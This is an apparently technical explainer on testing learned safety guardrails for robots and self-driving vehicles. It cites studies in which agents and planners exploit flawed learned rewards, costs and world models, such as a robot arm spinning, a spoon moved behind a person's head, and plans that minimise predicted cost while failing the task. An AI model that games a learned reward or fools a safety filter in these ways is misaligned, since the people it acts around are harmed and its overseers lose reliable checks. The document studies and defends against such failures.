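This design rules out one problem with probes, which is that the decoded information may go unused. The guardrail is a function $c(m(z))$ of the decoded map $m(z)$, so it uses the map by construction. If a person appears on the map in the robot's path, the constraint changes. But the guardrail responds to an actual person only if the decoder does, and any decoder errors or reliance on correlates carry over to the guardrail.

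Suppose a designer adds a hard rule that the car must stop whenever the earlier person probe, which relied mostly on the pavement, gives a positive output. The rule uses the probe's output perfectly, but the car will stop for nearly every empty pavement and fail to stop for nearly every person standing where there is no pavement.

JEPA-Shield's calibration doesn't protect against errors in the decoded map, because it covers only the robot's predicted motion. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues state that a guarantee would also require the constraint to allow for these errors. They say another system, *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), also calibrates for errors in its constraint predictions.

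The decoded map also keeps obstacles fixed in place while the plan runs. The car's plan covers up to 6.4 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about nine metres. The planner updates the map every 0.2 seconds, which should help, but the pedestrian is still stationary in each new plan.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates learning from the constraint more strictly. Learned risk heads rank the candidate plans, but a fixed program determines which plans are allowed, and no learned score can override it. The program checks each plan against a model of the robot's body and an estimate of which space is occupied. Even if its rules are perfect, the program will allow the robot to hit someone if the estimate marks the space where they are standing as free.

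## A learned cost that fits the data and fails when optimised

The vehicle that stopped on the hot disc avoided the visible burn but kept overheating, because its safety policy had searched for states that a learned classifier scored as safe. Researchers have studied this kind of failure most closely in reward functions learned from comparisons. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the same errors misdirect an agent that maximises a learned reward and a planner that minimises a learned cost.

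### Rewards learned from comparisons

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of its subject. In their main tasks, a simulated robot arm moves its tip to a target (Reacher), feeds a person with a spoon (Feeding) or scratches a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label the better trajectory in each of 52,326 pairs. The trajectories ranged from expert to random behaviour.

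A small network $\hat r$ learned to predict these labels. If $\hat r(A)$ is the network's total reward for trajectory $A$, the predicted probability that $B$ is better is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat r(B)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}$$

For example, if $B$'s total is 2 higher, this probability is 88%. A new agent then trained for a million steps on the learned reward alone.

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly (%) | Success, agent trained on learned reward (%) | Success, agent trained on true reward (%) | Learned reward of the first agent | Learned reward of the second agent |
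|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

As with the safety filters, a good score on recorded data did not guarantee good behaviour. The last two columns show that in every task the learned reward scored the failing agent higher than the successful one, so poor training of the agent doesn't explain the failure.

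In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement came with slightly higher rewards, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The effect was negligible at recorded speeds, but the agent could spin much faster. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds.

Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the learned reward depended on a relevant input in the wrong way. Let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in metres. The spoon was in front in most recordings, so $d$ and the distance $|d|$ were usually equal. But when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, a cost of $|d|$ is 0.2 and a cost of $d$ is −0.2, which is lower than the cost of 0 at the mouth. The learned reward penalised something close to $d$, so the agent moved the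 spoon towards the back of the person's head.

In a separate comparison, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward network. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward needed that information.

The accuracies in the table are less impressive than they look, because many pairs compare an expert with a nearly random arm. A more flexible network didn't solve the problem either. In one comparison, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on recorded states (distance 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states the agents reached (0.707 against 0.598).

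In HalfCheetah, however, where a simulated robot has to run, the reward function learned from the largest dataset correctly scored the better agent higher. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

### Two routes through a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a marked walkway or a loading bay. Human operators recorded the training data, half on each route. Someone is in the bay 40% of the time, but the operators stayed out when they saw someone working there, so people appear in only 2% of the bay images, compared with 90% of the walkway images. A cost head trained to detect people learns to use only the floor, giving the walkway a high cost and the bay a low one. It is right on 94% of held-out images.

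The planner now takes the bay on every trip and meets a person on 40% of them. On the states the planner reaches, the cost head is right only 60% of the time and misses every person. A cost that responded to people would have sent the robot through the bay only when the bay was empty.

The correlation between floor and people held in the recordings partly because the operators looked before entering. It no longer holds once the planner chooses the route. The search for a low cost leads the planner to the kind of mismatches that researchers had to create in the swapped-background experiments.

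Rare errors matter more when a planner searches over more plans. Suppose it considers 300 plans that would all hit someone, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of missing the danger in each. The chance that at least one plan looks safe is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Similar plans tend to share errors, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a bound on the damage. Let $J(a)$ be the true cost of a plan, $\hat J(a)$ its predicted cost, $\hat a$ the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $a^\star$ the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

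$$J(\hat a) - J(a^\star) \le 2 \max_a |\hat J(a) - J(a)|$$

The predicted cost of $\hat a$ is no higher than that of $a^\star$, and each prediction can be wrong by at most the maximum error. If no prediction is off by more than 3, the true cost of the chosen plan is at most 6 higher than that of the best plan. The maximum error covers every plan the planner considers, so a small average error on recordings doesn't limit it.

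You et al. argue that only underestimates of cost matter. Overestimating the cost of the best plan can also mislead the planner, but for a guardrail this usually causes an unnecessary detour, while an underestimate can cause a collision.

### Planners that search for too long

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in planners that use latent world models. The task cost was the predicted distance to a goal, and there was no guardrail. The main planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones around them and repeated this for 30 rounds. The researchers executed the current plan in a simulator after every round.

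In the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This share was between 14% and 68% in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six.

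Tian and colleagues traced the failures in Wall to training data in which the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The final plans exploited this error with actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions reduced the 52% to 5%. The original model's validation loss had looked normal.

A guardrail could fail here even if it responded perfectly to people in a latent, because the predicted future it scored would be wrong. In all but one of the failed plans in Wall, the predicted final state looked normal, in that it was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Replanning raised success in Wall to 88%, but it can't undo a collision.

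Large pretrained models can have the same problem when they supply the reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot trained to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model judging its success. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Its definition of exploitation includes any two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order, however small the difference, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

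### Asking better questions of the same data

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for a remedy when no new recordings can be collected. In some of their grid-world tasks, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a learned reward may be high whenever the agent stands still, even away from the goal.

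Chen and colleagues' method picks the recording whose rank would reveal most about the reward and asks a person to compare it with others until it has a place in a sorted list. Every pair in the list then provides a comparison. In a task with lava between the agent and the goal, the average return rose from 8.70 with ordinary preference learning to 17.65, and the standard deviation across five runs fell from 12.83 to 1.97. In a task about finding the right door, the average return barely changed (1.58 to 1.67). They describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

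In the warehouse, this method might find the few images of people in the bay and select them for human feedback. If the recordings contained no such images, no ranking of the recordings could separate the effect of people from that of the walkway.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, also ask people for their reasons. If a person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, the choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters, but a reason such as "because it picks up the large box" does. The method turns the reason into a vector and trains the reward to predict the choice from the part of the trajectory's representation that lies along that vector. When correlations like this one changed, it predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the alternatives. For a guardrail, a rater could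 say that a plan was worse because someone was within reach.

### Broader data and familiar states

Collecting more data can reduce these failures, but the benefit varies by task. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher. Tien and colleagues also tried to cover the situations the agent actually reached by labelling ten new trajectories from the latest agent, updating the reward and the agent, and repeating this 50 times. Performance remained poor, though they call this experiment preliminary. In the warehouse, images of the bay during working hours would help much more than the same number of extra images from the cautious operators.

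Another approach is to keep the planner close to familiar states. Tien and colleagues tried this by penalising states that a second network could distinguish from the recordings, but the agent did even worse because it learned to exploit that network too. They had trained the second network in advance and left it fixed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, kept updating theirs as the agent changed and got much better results.

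In one of their tasks, a learned agent gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients while optimising a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table gives the true reward, in thousands.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Original policy, before optimisation | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, penalty for unfamiliar choices of action | −74.8 |
| Flawed reward, penalty for unfamiliar states and actions | −47.6 |
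| True reward | −43.4 |

Penalising only the choice of action didn't help the agent improve on the original policy, because small changes in each dose can add up to a dangerous glucose level. The penalty on states and actions prevented most of the damage. Its strength was the best of several the researchers tried, judged by the true reward, which designers wouldn't normally have.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their penalty can prevent the agent from doing worse than the original policy, provided that it never enters a situation the original policy never entered. The penalty is based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which compares the share of time $\mu_\pi(s)$ that the agent spends in each situation with the original policy's share $\mu_0(s)$:

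$$\chi^2 = \sum_s \frac{\mu_\pi(s)^2}{\mu_0(s)} - 1$$

Keeping the planner close to familiar states protects people only if the measure of familiarity depends on whether people are present. In the warehouse, the occupied bay makes up 1% of the recordings and 40% of the planner's time, and the empty bay makes up 49% of the recordings and 60% of the planner's time. The divergence is $0.16/0.01 + 0.36/0.49 - 1 \approx 15.7$, so the penalty would be large. But if the familiarity measure responds only to the floor, it treats both cases as one situation that makes up half of the recordings, and the divergence is only $1/0.5 - 1 = 1$.

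A similar problem affects checks on the world model. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a model whose training data never shows a car entering a certain hazard. When the imagined car drives into the hazard, the next prediction moves it to a safe place that looks familiar. They therefore train several predictors, and their filter treats a proposed action as a failure if the predicted results differ too much. In a simulated task of pulling a block from a stack, failures fell from 30% with an ordinary latent filter to 20% with theirs, but their filter intervened more often (38% against 7%).

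Predictors trained on the same mistaken data can agree on the same mistake. In Wall, penalising disagreement among five predictors raised success to 61%. Tian and colleagues reached 76% with a small network that infers the actions from the predicted latents and penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This check brought no significant gain in the six combinations where the final plan seldom failed on problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Neither check would help in the warehouse if the world model predicted the bay and the worker correctly, because the error there is in the cost head.

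### Testing where the planner goes

You et al. found that a world model's error on recordings had almost no rank correlation with planning success (0.024), while its accuracy on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. They trained only three models for each combination of task and method, and choosing models by their accuracy on reachable states worked no better than choosing them by planning success. Still, the comparison supports measuring a guardrail on the states its planner reaches.

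Tests on recorded scenes are still necessary, and they would reveal the flaw in the warehouse cost, because removing people from images of the walkway would leave the cost unchanged. But a cost head that had learned to detect people on the walkway and ignore them in the bay would pass nearly every such test and fail on the trips the planner chose. Similarly, the Feeding reward responded correctly to the spoon in front of the face but wrongly to the spoon behind it.

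Developers therefore need to test whether the cost depends on people, using both the recordings and the states the planner reaches when it minimises the cost. They can collect the planner's states in a simulator, including states from plans it considered and rejected. A longer search, a different $\lambda$ or a retrained cost head can lead the planner to different states, so developers need to collect them again after each of these changes.

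## A test of whether a guardrail cost depends on a person's presence

Developers can separate a guardrail cost's response to people from its response to their usual surroundings by testing it on scenes with and without a person, in both usual and unusual places.

### Four kinds of scene

Suppose a self-driving delivery van usually meets pedestrians at marked crossings. Its developers build a stretch of road in a simulator and render it four times, with and without a painted crossing, and with and without a person standing 15 metres ahead in the van's path. Everything else stays the same, including the van's position, its speed of 8 m/s, its next few actions, the weather, the traffic and the buildings. The actions should be ones that would make the van hit the person, since a good guardrail cost need not depend on someone the van won't come near. The developers repeat this on many other roads.

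*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) similarly removes one object at a time from simulated driving scenes, keeps the rest of the scene fixed, and measures how much the object matters by the change in driving. Using a simulator also avoids the traces that editing a photograph can leave.

Here are invented mean costs for a guardrail that raises an alarm above 0.5:

| Place | Person | Nobody | Difference |
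|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing (usual) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| No crossing (unusual) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Difference | 0.69 | 0.70 | |

The person effect is the average change from adding a person, and the context effect is the average change from adding a crossing:

$$\text{person effect} = \frac{0.08 + 0.09}{2} = 0.085, \qquad \text{context effect} = \frac{0.69 + 0.70}{2} = 0.695$$

The crossing changes the cost about eight times as much as the person does. Suppose 47.5% of recorded scenes show a person at a crossing, 47.5% show neither, and the other two combinations make up 2.5% each. If each scene's cost stays near the mean for its kind, the alarm goes off at every crossing and nowhere else. It is then right about whether a person is present in 95% of scenes, but it misses every person who is away from a crossing. In the recordings, the average cost would still be 0.71 higher with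 a person in the scene than without one.

Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.165 would catch the missed people if costs varied very little within each kind of scene, though the alarm would still go off at every empty crossing. A lower threshold wouldn't help a planner that adds the cost to its score. Given two otherwise equal routes, one over an empty crossing (0.82) and one through a person on the open road (0.21), the planner would choose the route through the person. Raising the weight $\lambda$ would increase that route's advantage.

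Developers should also report the person's effect in each place separately. If a person's presence raised the cost by 0.40 at a crossing and lowered it by 0.23 elsewhere, the average effect would still be 0.085.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found a similar pattern with real medical images. They trained a network to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, which had different colour casts. The hospital matched the diagnosis in 98% of the training images. The network was 99.0% accurate on validation images with the same imbalance. On test images split equally between the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, it was 55.3% accurate overall and 9.2% accurate on the worst combination.

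### Screening recordings before building scenes

Building matched scenes takes work, so developers can first search their recordings for cues that the cost may be using. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes such a search for text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. The screen tests whether the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often for sentence pairs that contain such a cue than for pairs that don't.

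The equivalent test for the van compares the alarm rate at empty crossings with the rate on empty roads without crossings. In the invented example, these rates are 100% and 0%. A set of 2,000 recordings would include about 50 empty crossings, enough to show the difference without any editing.

The screen can't establish the cause, because empty crossings may differ from other empty roads in many ways. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore follow it with an intervention. One language model rewrites the text to remove the cue, a program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct answer hasn't changed. Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the classifier's predictions for the original and rewritten texts.

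All ten cues passed the screen for both classifiers Ravuru and Srivastava studied, BERT and its successor RoBERTa. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The cue most strongly associated with its label, with an odds ratio of 10.01, was not confirmed for either classifier. They conclude that a strong correlation between a cue and a label in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the cue.

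That cue is a weak example, though. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 percentage points, slightly more than for two of the cues they confirmed for BERT. It appears in only 1% of contradictions, so they may have had too few examples to confirm it.

A screen also can't find a cue that nobody has proposed. A language model proposed the cues for *UNMASK*, but a program had to be able to check the text for each one with a short test. The van's developers would need labels for every cue they want to screen, such as crossings, street lights and parked cars.

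### Edits that change the wrong thing

Developers could instead use an image generator to find the smallest realistic change that turns the alarm off, but this can mislead. In one of Delzer and Bender's datasets, smiling faces usually had a more opaque watermark. To change a prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generator sometimes made the watermark more opaque without changing the mouth, which Delzer and Bender call a false counterfactual.

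In the van example, such a search would tend to erase the crossing and leave the person in the road, because removing the person lowers the cost only from 0.90 to 0.82. The search could help developers discover that the cost relies on crossings. But to measure the effect of people, they have to decide what to change without looking at the cost.

Edits can also fail even when they look plausible. On another version of the tissue dataset, Delzer and Bender retrained the network with generated edits that looked plausible. Its average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but its accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't determine what was wrong with the edited images.

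A sham edit helps catch such problems. The developers make a change of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as adding a litter bin well away from the road, and measure how much the cost changes. If the sham edit raises the van's cost by 0.03, perhaps only 0.055 of the 0.085 is specific to the person. Manalu and colleagues make a similar correction when they edit a driving model's written reasoning. They measure how much the path changes, then subtract the change caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning.

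The developers also need to check that the person is visible in one image of each pair and absent from the other. In a simulator, they can count the person's pixels. For edited photographs, they need an independent detector and a check for remaining shadows, reflections and glare. A leftover shadow would make the person effect look too small, because the image without the person would still contain evidence of them. When Manalu and colleagues removed vehicles from camera images, they discarded any result in which the red glow of the tail lights remained.

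### Varying the person

The scenes should vary the person's distance, pose and clothing, and how much of the person is hidden, because a single standing figure is not enough. Each variation should appear equally often in usual and unusual places.

Distance matters partly because it changes how hard the van must brake. Yang and colleagues measure the danger by the deceleration needed to stop two metres short of the pedestrian, $v^2/(2(d-2))$ for speed $v$ and distance $d$. At 8 m/s, this is 2.5 m/s² for someone 15 metres away and 6.4 m/s² for someone 7 metres away, so the cost should usually be higher for the closer pedestrian. For five of the six driving policies they tested, seeing the pedestrian tended to help less when the van would have had to brake harder, although some of these correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero.

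Clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians may not help a camera system. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) warns that such clothing may make pedestrians invisible to automatic braking systems. The effect seems to depend on the vehicle. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* describes night tests in which the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

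Some scenes should also include a person whom the van will safely pass. Yang and colleagues score how little a plan changes when the pedestrian is removed from such a scene, with 1 meaning no change. SimLingo scored 0.44, and the other five policies scored between 0.65 and 0.84. A policy that ignored pedestrians would score 1, so this score is useful only alongside scenes that require a reaction.

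### Observed latents, predicted latents and the plan

The developers should measure the person's effect at three points: the cost of the observed latent, the cost of the predicted latents, and the chosen plan. Suppose they have retrained the van's cost head, and it now gives these costs on a road without a crossing (again, the numbers are invented):

| Latent that the cost head scores | Person | Nobody |
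|---|---|---|
| From the current image | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| From the image one second later | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Predicted for one second later | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The second row comes from having the simulator carry out the van's actions and encoding the resulting image. This comparison checks whether the person has left the camera's view by then. Here the person is still visible, and the cost head responds strongly to the real later image but hardly at all to the predicted one. The planner uses the predictions, so the van may drive on as though nobody were there.

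For the third measurement, the planner should start from the same random seed with and without the person. Otherwise, it may choose different plans just because it sampled different candidates. The developers should also repeat the comparison with $\lambda = 0$, because the task cost alone can change the plan.

Testers should then count how often the person's presence turns a collision into a safe pass, and how often it does the reverse. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, seeing the pedestrian prevented a collision in 9 of DiffusionDrive's cases and caused a collision in 5. For SimLingo, it prevented 21 collisions and caused 30.

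### From a result to a repair

A probe matched to the cost head helps locate the fault. The developers should train it on scenes from some roads and test it on scenes from the others. They need one probe for observed latents and another for predicted latents. In the table, a cost "responds" if adding a person moves it from below the alarm threshold to above it, with or without a crossing.

| Probe finds the person in | Cost responds in | Likely fault | First repair to try |
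|---|---|---|---|
| Neither latent | Neither latent | Encoder, or a camera that can't see the person | Train the encoder with labels for people, or add a sensor |
| Both latents | Neither latent | Cost head | Retrain it on equal numbers of all four kinds of scene |
| Observed latent only | Observed latent only | Prediction | Train the world model to keep people in its predictions |
| Both latents | Observed latent only | Cost head | Train it on predicted latents too |
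| Both latents | Both latents, but the plan still hits the person | Planner | Raise $\lambda$, or add a hard limit and a safe stop |
| Neither latent | At least one latent | Probe or edit | Give the probe more data and repeat the sham edit |

A guardrail can have several faults, so the developers need to rerun the whole test after each repair. The van's original cost belongs in the second row if probes can find the person in both latents. Retraining the cost's head revealed its weak response to predicted latents, which belongs in the third or fourth row, depending on the probe's result. If the table doesn't identify the fault, erasing features or patching activations may help find where information about the person stops affecting the cost.

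Retraining a cost head on equal numbers of each kind of scene may require many new scenes. Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layers of their networks on balanced data. With eight images per combination, accuracy on the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis rose from 9.2% to 23.0%. On a different task, with 93 images per combination, it rose from 48.1% to 70.8%. The smaller set probably helped less partly because its images came from the original training data and the network already classified them all correctly, so it had little left to learn from them.

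Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, repaired the representation instead. They trained a robot policy on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the views. The ordinary policy never completed the task it was given and often did one associated with the view, scoring 0.73 for this kind of substitution.

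They then trained an encoder to give the same clip similar latents under different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, and trained the policy to predict those latents. The new policy completed 58% of the swapped tasks, and its substitution score fell to 0.05. An encoder trained this way for a guardrail may learn to ignore bystanders if the designers treat them as part of the background.

### How many scenes are enough

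If a guardrail misses a person with probability $p$, the chance that it misses nobody in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is about 5%. So if the van's guardrail detects the person in all 300 cases, its developers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the general rule for drug trials that when no harmful events occur among $n$ patients, the upper limit on their rate is about $3/n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula that works for other confidence levels too. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 cases is about 1.5%.

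The cases have to be independent. Ten poses on each of 30 roads make 300 images, but if success depends entirely on the road, they count as only 30 cases, and the limit is about 10%. The limit is also weaker for smaller groups. If only 20 of the 300 cases show someone in reflective clothing at night, the limit for that group is about 14%.

The result applies only to the kinds of scene in the sample. The van's original guardrail would pass all 300 cases if they were all at crossings, and fail all 300 if none were. The sample therefore needs enough people in unusual places, including places that the planner reaches when it minimises the cost.

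Choosing between retrained versions of a guardrail also requires enough scenes of each kind. In Delzer and Bender's validation sets, each of the two rare combinations usually had only two images, so accuracy on it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found that picking a model by such scores was unreliable.

Ordinary recordings are an inefficient source of cases because most don't require a reaction. Yang and colleagues needed at most 14 frames to show that a lighting change moved every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. For most policies, they estimated that it would take 57 to 1,326 frames to show whether the policy responded to danger at all.

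Results from one city may not hold in another. Yang and colleagues measured five policies in Boston and recorded their predictions before testing the policies in Singapore. The policies ranked in roughly the same order on how far they planned to drive and how steady their plans were, but only 60% of the individual scores stayed within the ranges estimated in Boston. A guardrail that passes 300 cases in one city therefore needs to be tested on another set of cases before it is used in a new city.
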